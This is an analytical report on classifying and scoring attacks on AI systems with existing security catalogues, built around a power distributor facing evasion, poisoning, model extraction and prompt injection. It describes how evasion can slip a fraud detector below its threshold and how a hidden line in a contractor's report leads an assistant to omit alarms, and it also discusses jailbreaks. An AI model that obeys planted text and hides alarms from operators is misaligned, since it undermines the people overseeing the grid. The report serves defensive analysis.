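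Their argument starts from features, meaning numbers that a model computes from an input. Let *x* be a customer's readings, let *y* be +1 for fraud and −1 for honest use, and let *f* be a feature, scaled so that its average is zero. The feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the right answer:

average of *y* · *f*(*x*) > 0

It is robustly useful if this remains true after an attacker makes the worst change δ within some limit:

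average of the lowest value of *y* · *f*(*x* + δ) > 0

A non-robust feature passes only the first test. If the first average is 0.05 and a small change to the readings can always move *f* by 0.1 in the wrong direction, the second average is −0.05. The feature helps the model on unaltered data but misleads it under attack. Ordinary training rewards accuracy on such unaltered data, so the model uses the feature anyway.

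Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea on small photographs of ten kinds of object. They altered each photograph, too slightly for a person to notice, so that an existing classifier mistook it for another kind, chosen at random. They then relabelled the photograph to match the mistake, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new classifier on only these pictures and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels. It got about 63% right, where guessing would get 10%. In a harder version, every dog received the same wrong label, so the visible shapes were consistently misleading, and the new classifier still got about 44%. The invisible alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in real cats and dogs.

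The bakery can exploit many weak patterns at once. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard technique, the fast gradient sign method, which shifts the inputs in the direction that increases the model's error. Suppose the detector multiplies each of a month's 720 hourly readings by a weight, adds up the results and orders an inspection if the score exceeds 5. The bakery's score is 8. If the weights average 0.1 in size and the owner can shift each reading by 0.05 kilowatt-hours in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 720 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 3.6, to 4.4, and the detector doesn't order an inspection.

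An engineer looking for the bug would find 720 weights, each of which might improve detection among customers who aren't trying to fool the detector. Bishop's method is to break a flaw into conditions and remove one of them. It doesn't work well here, because removing any single weight hardly changes the score.

Some adversarial examples, however, exploit a quirk of a particular model. In a reply called *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed alterations that fooled one classifier but contained no pattern from which a new classifier could learn. A distributor that discovers a missed theft would find it hard to tell which kind of evasion the thief used.

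Defenders of the old categories can reply that fault models already cover failures in which no part is broken. Avižienis and colleagues include systems that meet their specification but fail because the specification was wrong. The detector's specification, in effect, was to make as few mistakes as possible on past readings, and it did not account for customers who would adjust their readings to fool the detector. That omission is a human, non-malicious development fault. Their scheme also counts weaknesses that developers deliberately accept to save money, so it can cover a distributor that knew the detector was easy to fool and used it anyway.

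I think this reply succeeds on coverage and fails on defence.

"Design error" would describe nearly every model trained in the ordinary way, so the label can't distinguish a fragile detector from a sturdier one. The usual remedy is adversarial training, in which developers add altered examples to the training data. This tends to reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs, so the distributor would have to decide how many extra visits to honest customers it will accept to catch more thieves like the bakery owner.

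### Attacks through permitted inputs

Many attacks on models seem to skip the access step in Howard's classification. Foundjem and colleagues point out that an attacker with no inside knowledge can query a public model as a legitimate user and observe the answers. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Raouf, 2026) lists other channels that owners leave open on purpose, including documents, images, sensor readings and comments on support tickets. In one of its examples, an inspection model misses a critical defect because someone manipulated the image, while every control on the computers remains intact.

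However, earlier incidents also involved permitted inputs. The status requests that flooded the distributor's message queue were ones the server was set up to accept. In the 2015 attack in Ukraine, the attackers tied up a call centre by telephoning it, which anyone may do. Older taxonomies classed both cases as denial of service, regardless of whether each message was allowed.

Howard's category of unauthorised use can also stretch to cover extraction, if the distributor's contract forbids customers to train a copy. Without that clause, the competitor's use is authorised. The classification depends on a contract that the people monitoring the network have probably never read, so two analysts could classify identical traffic differently.

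It is harder to find a rule that stops the attack and lets other users through. A limit on message rates does this fairly well for the flood. But the competitor's 50,000 queries, spread over 100 days, come to 500 a day. An honest customer who checks each of 500 transformers daily sends the same number, so a rate limit would stop both or neither. The distributor could look for odd sequences of queries, such as those about transformers that no real network would contain, but a patient competitor can use realistic queries.

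### Instructions and data

NIST's catalogue compares prompt injection with SQL injection. David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), calls the comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. David C had noticed that the comparison often led security staff with web application experience to misunderstand prompt injection.

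Both sides agree about what happens in the attack but differ over what a defender should expect from a repair. A database treats commands and stored data differently, so programmers can enforce the separation. With a parameterised query, the program fixes the command in advance and passes the user's text separately, and the database never interprets that text as a command. A language model has no such separation to enforce. It predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it, so the contractor's hidden line and the distributor's own instructions both affect the prediction.

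Developers can train a model to prioritize their instructions, or they can mark outside text as data. David C thinks these methods can reduce the risk, but warns against products that claim to stop prompt injection. Blocking known phrases is weaker still, because an attacker can rephrase the instruction in endless ways. SQL injection, by contrast, peaked around 2010 and is now rare, because better defaults and programming removed the cause.

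Allahbakhsh and colleagues are a little more hopeful. They cite two research projects, Instruction Hierarchy and StruQ, that try to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. They conclude that this separation is fragile and hard to validate over many steps, but not impossible. The difference matters little to an operator at present, because neither position would justify letting the assistant control a circuit breaker.

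David C suggests an older category, the confused deputy. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) described a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to a folder that also held the owner's billing records. A user who had no right to change those records asked the compiler to save its debugging output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the records. A system can prevent this by requiring users to supply their own permission along with the file name.

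David C thinks a language model, unlike that compiler, is "inherently confusable", so no repair can remove the confusion and designers have to limit what a confused model can do. David C quotes a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. This is close to the remedy for Hardy's compiler, except that ordinary software outside the model enforces it.

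The rule would stop the contractor's report from opening breakers, but not the attack in the table, because leaving alarms out of a summary requires no special privilege. The distributor would also need an ordinary program that prints the full list of alarms next to the summary, whatever the assistant writes.

Prompt injection also resembles social engineering. People, like language models, receive instructions and information in the same language, and phishing emails exploit this. A company that can't make its clerks immune to deception can still require a second signature on large payments. This safeguard is closer to David C's advice than anything in the SQL precedent is, so an analyst who must choose an old category for prompt injection would get better defences from social engineering than from code injection. The ten risk types in the exercise include neither category, and Verizon added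 social engineering only in its later revision.

The analogy with employees is limited. A lie that fools one clerk may not fool the next, but Allahbakhsh and colleagues cite work showing that attackers can automate harmful prompts and transfer them between models. If several distributors use the same assistant, a harmful prompt that works at one will probably work at the others.

### Resources or behaviour

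Allahbakhsh and colleagues make a more general case for new categories. Penetration testers, who are authorised to attack a system to find its weaknesses, usually show success by obtaining something, such as a password, a file or control of a server. Allahbakhsh and colleagues describe a security team's AI assistant that reads a planted web page, treats the text as an instruction and downgrades a serious incident. As a result, the team never hears about the incident, even though the attacker has obtained nothing.

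They therefore separate three layers: computing resources, the behaviour that models shape, and operational objectives such as handling incidents correctly. They define penetrating an AI system as inducing behaviour that violates an objective, within stated assumptions about what the attacker can do, so not every wrong output counts. A tester has to show a feasible path for an attacker, the resulting behaviour and the objective it violated.

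An attack may also succeed only some of the time, because a model can respond differently to the same text. Suppose the hidden line works in 3 of 20 trials, or 15%. If the contractor puts it in ten reports and the trials are independent, the chance that it works at least once is 1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 80%. A tester who tried it once and saw it fail would have reported that the system was safe. Software flaws can be intermittent too, but this is normal for language models, and a yes-or-no "vulnerability" column would omit the success rate, which is the most useful number.

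Much of the rest would be familiar to a reliability engineer. Avižienis and colleagues already define a failure by the service that users receive, not by the condition of the machine. The three layers resemble SFR's chain from state to performance, but add a link to the operator's purpose. Allahbakhsh and colleagues mainly change the standard of success in penetration testing, and they present this as an extension of existing practice. They note that conventional testers already consider operational disruption, and that Rosenberg and colleagues had earlier connected attacks on models to confidentiality, integrity and availability.

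Their definition also handles extraction poorly. The competitor's queries get correct answers from the transformer model, which violates no obvious operational objective. The distributor could declare the model's secrecy an objective, but it could make any kind of loss a violation that way. The old property of confidentiality fits this case better.

Other categories of impact also carry over. ATT&CK's industrial impacts can cover all four attacks in the exercise. The missing alarms are a manipulation of view, the copied model is at least close to a theft of operational information, and the stolen power and the low forecasts cause a loss of revenue. Foundjem and colleagues contrast traditional threats with threats to machine learning in a table, but the impacts they list for the two overlap. They list data loss, financial damage and downtime for traditional threats, and degraded accuracy,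 privacy leakage, unavailability and theft of intellectual property for threats to machine learning. Privacy leakage is a form of data loss, and an unavailable model is a form of downtime.

The entries on defences differ much more. Foundjem and colleagues list firewalls, antivirus software, patching and intrusion detection for traditional threats. For machine learning, they list adversarial training, differential privacy and secure model architectures. An operator could therefore keep its old impact categories for reporting losses and still need new categories for choosing defences.

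*Characterizing Security Effects of OSS Vulnerabilities in Agent Systems* (2026) offers some evidence that old labels for effects work in new systems. It examined 52 cases of vulnerabilities in open-source software for AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. In 51 cases, runtime evidence confirmed an effect, and all 51 effects had the same basic structure:

effect = (root change, objects or states affected, further outcome)

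The root change is the earliest security-relevant effect of the flaw while the software runs. A further outcome followed in 42 cases. The study labelled the consequences using CWE, a catalogue of software weaknesses, and found information exposure in 32 cases and unintended access to resources in 28. Those counts add up to more than 51, so some cases need more than one label. The evidence concerns flaws in the software around the models, so it doesn't show that the same labels would suit the bakery, whose readings exploit no software flaw.

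### Schemes made for machine learning

Researchers who studied attacks on spam filters and intrusion detectors had begun to build their own scheme well before language models were common. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, classified attacks on three axes:

- Influence: A causative attack changes what the model learns. An exploratory attack leaves the training alone and works on the finished model.
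- Specificity: A targeted attack concerns particular inputs, such as one bakery's readings. An indiscriminate attack concerns a broad class of them.
- Security violation: The attack harms integrity or availability.

Two choices on each of three axes give eight classes. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), which shares its title with NIST's later catalogue, added privacy as a third type of violation. This raised the total to 12 and gave attacks that reveal training data their own classes.

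The words "integrity" and "availability" come from the CIA triad, but their meaning changes when they are applied to attacks on models. An online textbook from eCampusOntario summarises the version that Barreno and colleagues published in 2010. An integrity attack increases false negatives, such as spam that gets through the filter, and an availability attack increases false positives, such as real mail that the filter blocks. Huang and colleagues describe an availability attack that makes a spam filter useless while the computer keeps running normally. The attacker sends spam full of ordinary dictionary words. When the filter trains on these messages, it learns to associate the words with spam and blocks so much legitimate mail that users may turn it off.

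This definition suits detectors. The bakery's undetected theft, for example, is a false negative and therefore an integrity violation. But the definition doesn't suit the load forecaster, which produces a number of megawatts and has no positives or negatives. An analyst could call low forecasts an integrity violation in the ordinary CIA sense, but would then be using "integrity" in two senses in the same table.

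Even schemes made for machine learning can classify the same attack on a detector differently. NIST's catalogue lists the poisoning of an industrial detector as an availability attack. The poisoned detector missed attacks, and these misses are false negatives, so the 2010 definitions would make the poisoning an integrity attack. An operator that combined records from both sources would have to relabel one set before counting attacks by type.

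NIST's 2025 catalogue still classifies attacks by the property they violate, but it adds misuse as a category for generative models and replaces "causative" and "exploratory" with the stage of learning at which the attack occurs. It also classifies attacks by what the attacker can do and knows, using the same three levels of knowledge as Foundjem and colleagues. A white-box attacker knows the model's design and may have its parameters or training data, a gray-box attacker knows part of this, and a black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs.

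The most useful part of NIST's catalogue for the four attacks in the exercise is its list of attacker capabilities, because each attack relies on a different one. The bakery controls inputs to a finished model, the supplier controls training data, and the competitor has query access. The contractor has what the catalogue calls resource control, the ability to change material that a generative model will read. Identifying the capability also helps the distributor decide what to restrict or check. It can compare the total of its customers' readings with a meter at the local transformer, check the supplier's records against old bills, give less precise answers to queries, and keep contractors' text away from the assistant that summarises alarms.

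| Dimension | Older counterpart | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Influence, or stage of learning | Development or use, in Avižienis and colleagues' fault classes | Outsiders can affect development by supplying data, and every retraining gives them another chance |
| Specificity | Choice of victim, such as one company or many | The target can be a few inputs to a model that otherwise works well |
| Violated property | CIA | Definitions based on kinds of error, and misuse of generative models |
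| Attacker's knowledge | Insider or outsider | Knowing the parameters lets an attacker calculate which change to an input will work |
| Attacker's capability | Howard's access categories | Control of data or text can replace access to a computer |

Howard's "theft of service" is a partial precedent for misuse. Someone who tricks a public chatbot into giving instructions that its owner has forbidden uses the service without authorisation and without other users noticing. But the victim in Howard's category is the computer's owner, while the victim of misuse may be someone who has never heard of the chatbot.

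The division between training and use is harder to apply to language models than to the detectors Barreno and colleagues designed it for. Allahbakhsh and colleagues include an assistant's memory, the notes it keeps from one task to the next, among the things an attacker can influence. If the assistant saves the contractor's line in its notes and rereads them every morning, the attack lasts for months, as poisoning does. But the model's parameters haven't changed, and the distributor can undo the damage by deleting one line.

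## How official catalogues were extended to AI

The maintainers of the public catalogues of flaws and attacks have had to decide whether attacks on AI models need new categories, a question researchers can leave open. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives a number to each known flaw in a particular product. CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) lists the types of mistake that lead to such flaws. ATT&CK records what attackers do. MITRE has the leading role in all three. The missing length check in the distributor's SCADA program would get a CVE number, its CWE type would be a buffer overflow, and an ATT&CK technique would describe an intruder's use of it to run code.

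MITRE's changes for AI are evidence of how well its old categories fit attacks on AI systems. MITRE has a reason to reuse those categories even where the fit is poor, because its users already know them and probably don't want to learn new ones. An added category is therefore stronger evidence that the old ones don't fit than a reused category is that they do.

### What ATLAS took from ATT&CK

MITRE and Microsoft launched ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, in 2020. In November 2023, MITRE extended it to cover more attacks on language models, according to Livesay's (2023) *MITRE updates threat framework to address generative AI, large language model vulnerabilities*. Version 2026.07 of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 tactics, 14 of which link to a tactic in ATT&CK. The other two have no counterpart there.

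The first of the two tactics, AI model access, covers the kinds of access an attacker can have to a model, from full knowledge of its internals to control of the physical place where its data is collected. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, a glossary entry for security staff, explains that this is a separate tactic because someone who holds a model's parameters can do far more than someone who can only query it. The second, AI attack staging, covers preparation, such as training a stand-in model to practise on, poisoning the target model or crafting misleading inputs. MITRE warns that attackers can do some of this offline, which makes it hard to prevent.

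The four attacks on the distributor's models could each go under one new tactic and one borrowed tactic.

| Attack | New tactic | Borrowed tactic |
|---|---|---|
| The bakery hides its theft from the fraud detector | AI model access: the owner controls the place where the meter takes readings | Impact: the detector misses the theft |
| The supplier alters consumption records | AI attack staging: the records poison the forecaster | Persistence: the effect survives a change of every password |
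| The competitor copies the transformer model | AI model access: a paid account | Exfiltration: theft of an AI asset |
| The contractor hides a line in a report | AI model access: the assistant reads the report | Execution: prompt injection |

The distributor's Scheme B had no category for how an attack begins. The new tactics describe this, while most of the borrowed tactics describe the attack's results.

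Some borrowed tactics fit loosely. MITRE defines execution in ATLAS as running code that the attacker controls, but the contractor's line contains no code to run. ATLAS narrows defence evasion to avoiding detection by security software that uses AI. Fooling a load forecaster is therefore an evasion attack but not defence evasion, and an analyst in a hurry could easily confuse the two.

MITRE apparently dropped four of the tactics that ATLAS had borrowed from ATT&CK and later restored them. According to MITRE's release notes, *October 2021* (2021), ATLAS then had 16 tactics, 14 of them imported from ATT&CK. But the current entries for privilege escalation and credential access date from October 2023, command and control from April 2024, and lateral movement from October 2025. All four concern an intruder's progress through a network, which matters little if the target is a classifier that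 only answers queries, but more once companies give models tools and accounts. Under lateral movement, MITRE notes that AI agents commonly have more permissions than ordinary users. If MITRE restored the tactics for this reason, some attacks on AI are becoming more like ordinary intrusions.

The number of tactics in ATLAS has barely changed, but the number of techniques has more than tripled. It had 30 techniques in October 2021. MITRE counted 66 in September 2025, and CyberDefenders counts roughly 101 in the May 2026 release, or about 170 with sub-techniques. ATLAS gained about as many techniques in those eight months as in the previous four years. This may be partly because publishing became easier. CTID, a MITRE centre that works with companies on defence research, set up new ways to propose techniques and moved ATLAS to monthly releases.

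It is harder to say how many of these techniques are specific to AI. MITRE links a technique to ATT&CK if it has a counterpart there, but it does this inconsistently, so counting the techniques without links would exaggerate how much MITRE had to invent. For example, the technique of searching open technical databases has sub-techniques for journals, pre-print repositories and company blogs. MITRE links the repositories and the blogs to ATT&CK but not the journals, although reading a journal is no more specific to AI than reading a blog. Looking up published research on a model's weaknesses also has no link, although attackers have always done the same with ordinary software. Collecting the public models and datasets that a victim may have used is a better example of a new technique.

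Unlike ATT&CK, ATLAS includes attacks that have worked only in research. Since September 2025, MITRE has labelled each technique "feasible", "demonstrated" or "realized", where "feasible" means it has worked in a research or academic setting. A distributor that estimates likelihoods should keep these labels, because otherwise an attack that has worked only in a laboratory would count the same as one that criminals have used.

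MITRE has since begun adding attacks on AI to ATT&CK itself. The October 2026 release added "AI-focused and AI-enabled" techniques to the part for office networks. *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, a study guide by Rees, lists direct and indirect prompt injection among them, both under execution. The release notes mention no such additions to the industrial part. The new techniques would suit a distributor whose language model runs on the office network, but not one worried about the anomaly detector beside its control equipment.

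Keeping the two catalogues consistent is another problem. In April 2026, MITRE split ATT&CK's defence evasion tactic into stealth and defence impairment. ATLAS still had the single tactic in version 2026.07, so an analyst who moves a defence evasion case from ATLAS to ATT&CK has to decide which of the two new tactics it belongs to.

Operators may not find a defence against an attack technique even when it is well classified. D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defensive methods, matches attacks with defences through the files, processes and other objects that both involve. It includes the ATLAS entry for prompt injection, but MITRE has defined no such objects for it, so an operator who looks it up there finds no matching defences.

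### When a model flaw gets a CVE number

CVE numbers have practical consequences that ATLAS entries lack. If a scanner finds version 2.2.31 of the Apache web server, it can match that version to the flaw CVE-2017-9788 and recommend an update. US federal agencies have to patch "known" vulnerabilities, which in practice means those with CVE numbers. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) therefore asked, in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, what would happen if flaws in machine learning got CVE numbers too. They considered six kinds of work: discovering flaws, receiving reports, analysing them, coordinating the people involved, disclosing the flaw and responding to it.

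They distinguish flaws in a product's configuration, in its code, in a protocol it uses and in an underlying algorithm. The existing system works for flaws in the code of machine-learning libraries. For example, a buffer overflow in TensorFlow, a widely used library, got a number like any other. Developers can correct such code, and users can install the new version.

Flaws in algorithms are harder to handle, and security staff have had little practice with them. Spring and colleagues think staff last had to handle one probably in 2008, when researchers showed practical attacks on MD5, an algorithm that computes short fingerprints of files. That weakness has a CVE number, so there is a precedent for cataloguing algorithm flaws. But users of MD5 could switch to a stronger algorithm, while the distributor has no obvious replacement for ordinary training, which teaches the fraud detector to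 rely on patterns the bakery can manipulate.

A number for this weakness might also be too broad to be useful. Under the rules that Spring and colleagues quote, if many products share something that can't be used securely, a flaw in it gets a single number. One number for adversarial examples would probably apply to the distributor's fraud detector, load forecaster and transformer model. The scanner would flag all three every week without showing the engineers which to deal with first.

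Spring and colleagues still see a benefit in assigning CVE numbers. Academic researchers know a great deal about attacks on learning algorithms but have no clear line of communication to the people who run the systems. Both groups could recognise CVE numbers, and assigning them would introduce researchers to operators' concerns.

The CVE rules neither require nor exclude CVE numbers for flaws in AI models. As of 2020, the programme had no strict definition of a vulnerability and left most decisions to about 120 organisations authorised to assign numbers. If a product's owner considers an issue a vulnerability, the assigning organisation must accept that. If the issue violates the product's security policy, the organisation should treat it as a vulnerability, and if it merely has a negative impact, the organisation may. Two companies that sell equally fragile fraud detectors could get different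 results if one reports the weakness as a vulnerability and the other calls it normal behaviour.

Few flaws in AI models had received CVE numbers by 2024, although CVE as a whole already had about 140,000 entries in 2020. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) names two that MITRE recognised in machine-learning systems, not counting flaws in libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch. One let an attacker use a language model to run code on another computer, which ordinary software flaws can also allow. The other was in a system from the security company Proofpoint. An attacker who collected many emails with the scores the system gave them could train a copy of its model and use the copy to find emails that would get through.

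Skylight Cyber, a security company, found a similar weakness, a way to bypass Cylance's malware detector. CERT/CC, which uses its own definition of a vulnerability, published a note about it, but nobody assigned it a CVE number.

Cattell and colleagues explain why such cases are hard to judge. Everyone expects a model to make some mistakes, so a single mistake isn't a flaw. Suppose the distributor's fraud detector misses 5% of thefts in normal use. A report of one missed theft adds almost no information, but a method that lets any customer raise that rate to 90% deserves attention. Someone has to set a threshold between these two cases, which isn't necessary for a buffer overflow. Repairs are also harder to track. Many companies offer their models only as online services and retrain them without showing users a version number, so after a repair nobody outside the company can reproduce the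 problem.

One proposal is a separate process for "flaws", defined as unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope. Developers would publish the intent and scope in advance, and an independent panel would settle disputes. This would help only if the published statements were specific. For example, if a developer wrote that a detector finds "unusual consumption" and didn't mention customers who adapt to it, the panel would have little basis for a decision.

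### Weakness types for AI

CWE is easier to extend because its entries describe kinds of mistake and don't need a particular product or version. Its entries for AI include CWE-1039, added in 2018, which covers recognition systems that handle adversarial inputs badly. In 2024 it added CWE-1426, for software that fails to check a generative model's output, and CWE-1427, for prompt injection.

GCVE's *CWE 1427*, a copy of the prompt injection entry, places it under CWE-77, command injection. This placement is close to the comparison with SQL injection that David C of the NCSC calls dangerous. The entry's official title, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", also implies a reliable fix, which language models don't have. The entry is more helpful on where to look, advising developers to treat any external source that may hold untrusted data as potentially malicious. A distributor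 that followed this advice would have been suspicious of the contractor's report.

*Prompt Injection*, a web page that compares how different catalogues label the attack, lists six CWE entries for it, including CWE-1427, command injection, code injection, badly encoded output and unchecked output. Some of these weaknesses allow the injection to work, and others allow it to do damage afterwards. Bishop and Bailey's objection that one flaw can fit several classes also applies here.

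Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli (2024), in *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software*, argue that CVE and CWE suit static flaws in code and can't fully capture weaknesses that come from data or from a model's behaviour. They go too far in writing that no framework equivalent to CWE exists for AI, given CWE-1039. But a handful of entries is a thin basis for sorting attacks on models, and they propose a separate list, AI-CWE, with four classes:

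- Weak validation lets malicious samples into the system.
- Data handling lacks filtering and normalisation.
- The learning algorithm can't cope with crafted inputs.
- Privacy safeguards are missing or inadequate.

The first three classes overlap badly. The supplier's false consumption records fit all three, because they got past validation, nobody filtered them, and the learning algorithm couldn't handle them. The bakery's readings fit at least the second and third. Extraction doesn't clearly fit any class, because the privacy class concerns data and the competitor took a model.

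An example from Fazelnia and colleagues shows why the overlap is a problem. Their sample entry, "inadequate input filtering", describes a weakness that arises at inference and lets an attacker mislead a model without changing it, which is evasion. In a separate table, they give a defence for the same weakness, but it targets poisoning, and developers have to apply it before or during training. An engineer who followed the entry to that defence could clean the fraud detector's training data, which would not stop the bakery from altering its readings.

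Their format for recording individual vulnerabilities is better than their classes. It has 15 fields, including the model, the root cause, what an attacker needs and the mitigation. Their example is a membership inference attack on commercial prediction services. The weakness type is only "lack of appropriate privacy safeguard", but the root cause is that the service reveals its full list of prediction scores. The mitigations follow from that cause and include returning only the most likely classes, rounding the scores, or training with differential privacy. The useful information is in the free-text fields, which are the hardest to count.

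### Malicious files and careless applications

Two studies from November 2026 applied the existing catalogues to AI software on a large scale. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, studied model files that carry hidden programs. Developers often download trained models from public sites such as Hugging Face, and some file formats can hold code that runs as soon as someone loads the model. A distributor's engineer who downloads a forecasting model could give an attacker the passwords on a planning computer, even if the model forecasts accurately.

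Ali and Case built ModelShield, a tool that loads and runs each model while recording its requests to the operating system. It compares these requests with 195 patterns of malicious behaviour. In one pattern, the model opens a file that holds a login key, reads it, connects to an outside address and sends data there. The patterns fall into eight classes, including information theft (83 patterns), system manipulation (34), persistence (21), remote control (16) and ransomware (8). Ali and Case matched all eight classes to existing ATT&CK techniques, 52 in total, without adding any for AI.

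The tool scanned 145,000 models and found 41 malicious ones, or about one in 3,500. One of them, which gave an attacker remote control of the computer, had been downloaded 108 times in its three days online.

The complete match with ATT&CK is less impressive than it looks, because ModelShield reports only what a model does to the computer, which excludes the attacks that don't fit ATT&CK. Suppose an attacker has trained a forecasting model to predict low demand on cold evenings. It would make the same requests to the operating system as an untampered model, so the tool would pass it. Ali and Case apply this limit even to hidden code. The tool missed 37 of the 84 malicious files in a standard test set, and 23 of those 37 ran but did only things it doesn't count as harmful, such as printing a message.

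*Fast Decisions, Hidden Risks* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers mistakes in applications that use System One models, a new kind of model that returns a choice or a score with a probability instead of free text. The first, Jev, came out in September 2026. An application might ask such a model whether a command is safe and run it if the answer is yes. By late November, Li and colleagues had collected 1,359 vulnerabilities from 523 of these applications, mostly by searching developers' reports on the code-sharing site GitHub. They found no CVE records for them, possibly because the applications were so new.

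They assigned CWE types by hand and needed 135 of them. They then decided not to use these as their main categories, for several reasons:

- Some types are too coarse. CWE-863, incorrect authorisation, covers an application that skips a required check by the model. It also covers one that accepts the model's verdict where the rules require a person's approval.
- Some related mistakes are in different types. Failing to check that an answer is of the right kind is CWE-1287, and failing to check that its probabilities add up to one is CWE-1288.
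- Some types contain others. Storing secrets unencrypted in a file (CWE-313) is a special case of storing them unencrypted (CWE-312).

Some reports also lacked the information needed to choose any type. Li and colleagues replaced the 135 types with 17 of their own, based on how the application fails.

Only the first complaint has much to do with AI. The other two would apply equally to a program that processes invoices. However, the coarse type, "incorrect authorisation", accurately describes two faults that need different repairs, and the difference matters to the distributor. If a program opens a breaker without checking the model's output, a programmer has to restore that check. If it opens the breaker on the model's approval when the rules require an operator's, the programmer has to add a step for the operator.

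One of their examples shows that the fault can lie outside the model. A user asked an application that controls a house to lock the front door. The developer had told the model that the option "turn off" included locking, so the model correctly chose "turn off". But the application's code treated "turn off" as the command to unlock and opened the door, so retraining the model would not have fixed the problem.

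Only 35 of the 1,359 vulnerabilities (2.6%) involved an application trusting text or evidence that an outsider could have planted. Far more involved sending private data to the wrong place (202) or enforcing a policy incompletely (172). These counts don't show that attacks on the models themselves are rare, because Li and colleagues kept a report only if it showed a concrete weakness in code that worked with the model, and people seldom file a bug report because a model can be fooled.

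### Whether the flaw has to be in ordinary code

The two studies are consistent with the idea that old categories transfer best when the flaw is in ordinary code around a model, but both covered mainly such code, so they provide little evidence about flaws in the model itself. The CVE cases are a better comparison because they include both kinds of flaw. The TensorFlow overflow got a CVE number without difficulty, but the Cylance bypass didn't get one.

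The Proofpoint case doesn't follow this division. Copying a model from its answers is an attack on what the model has learned, yet it still received a CVE number. According to Cattell and colleagues, the remedy was to limit the information that the system gave out, so an ordinary programmer could repair the flaw even though it was arguably in the model. This suggests that where a flaw can be repaired matters more than where it lies, at least for CVE and CWE, whose users mostly want to know what to change. But this is a single case, and the owner's willingness to call the problem a vulnerability may have mattered as much.

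By the same reasoning, the distributor could more usefully record the incident with the contractor's hidden line as a design mistake in the display software, which shows the assistant's summary on the morning screen without the full list of alarms. No programmer at the company can stop the assistant from obeying text in reports, but someone would be responsible for fixing the display, and an engineer could check the next week whether it had been fixed.

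## Tests of scoring and labelling for attacks on AI

After the distributor has categorised the contractor's hidden line, it still has to decide how urgently to deal with the line. Security teams usually use scoring systems for this, which turn a few facts about a flaw into a number or a priority. Security specialists designed most of these systems for ordinary software. If the systems also suit attacks on AI models, they should rank serious attacks above trivial ones, and different assessors should reach similar scores.

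### Four scoring systems and 56 attacks

In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) applied four scoring systems to 56 published attacks on language models. They chose eight attacks for each of seven groups: white-box jailbreaks, black-box jailbreaks, prompt injection, evasion, model extraction, membership inference and poisoning. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce something its owner has forbidden.

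| System | What the assessor rates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DREAD, from Microsoft | Damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, each from 1 to 10 | Average of the five |
| CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) | Where the attacker has to be, how complex the attack is, the privileges and help from users it needs, whether it affects anything beyond the flawed component, and the harm to each CIA property | Score from 0 to 10 |
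| OWASP Risk Rating, from the Open Web Application Security Project | 15 factors, including the attacker's skill, ease of discovery, the CIA properties and damage to reputation | Likelihood × impact |
| SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization) | Whether anyone has exploited the flaw, its usefulness to attackers, and its technical and safety impact | Defer, scheduled, out-of-cycle or immediate |

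CVSS has the most complicated arithmetic. The assessor picks a word for each factor, and the system replaces each word with a fixed number. One of the white-box jailbreaks adds a computed string of characters to the end of a prompt. Its ratings were network access, high complexity, no privileges, no help from another user, and effects beyond the flawed component (a "changed scope"). The harm was low for confidentiality, high for integrity and none for availability. The calculation, under version 3.1 of CVSS, is:

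combined harm = 1 − (1 − 0.22)(1 − 0.56)(1 − 0) ≈ 0.657

impact = 7.52 × (0.657 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.657 − 0.02)^15 ≈ 4.72

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 2.22

score = 1.08 × (4.72 + 2.22) ≈ 7.49, which CVSS rounds up to 7.5

If the assessor decides that the scope is unchanged, a simpler formula applies and the score is 6.5, which is "medium" instead of "high". Scope is hard to judge for a jailbreak because it's unclear whether the text a model produces counts as part of the model.

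### How much the ratings varied

Mansour Bahar and Wazan reasoned that a factor can't help rank attacks if it has nearly the same value for all of them, so they measured how much each factor varied within each group of eight.

For numerical ratings they used the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. The white-box jailbreaks scored 9, 6, 7, 6, 9, 8, 6 and 9 for reproducibility. The mean is 7.5 and the standard deviation is 1.32, so the coefficient is 1.32 ÷ 7.5 ≈ 18%. For ratings in words they used entropy:

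H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the share of attacks with each value. Seven of the eight poisoning attacks had "network" as their attack vector (the place an attacker works from) and one had "local", so H = −(7/8 × log₂ 7/8 + 1/8 × log₂ 1/8) ≈ 0.54. If all eight had the same value, H would be 0, and an even split between two values would give 1.

Most factors barely varied. The attack vector was "network" for 55 of the 56 attacks. Mansour Bahar and Wazan counted 53 attacks with a proof of concept, although their lists show 52. They also counted three that attackers were actively using and one in neither category. DREAD's damage rating had a coefficient of variation below 10% in five of the seven groups. Mansour Bahar and Wazan thought CVSS's complexity rating was its most useful factor, but concluded that the existing systems are inadequate for these attacks.

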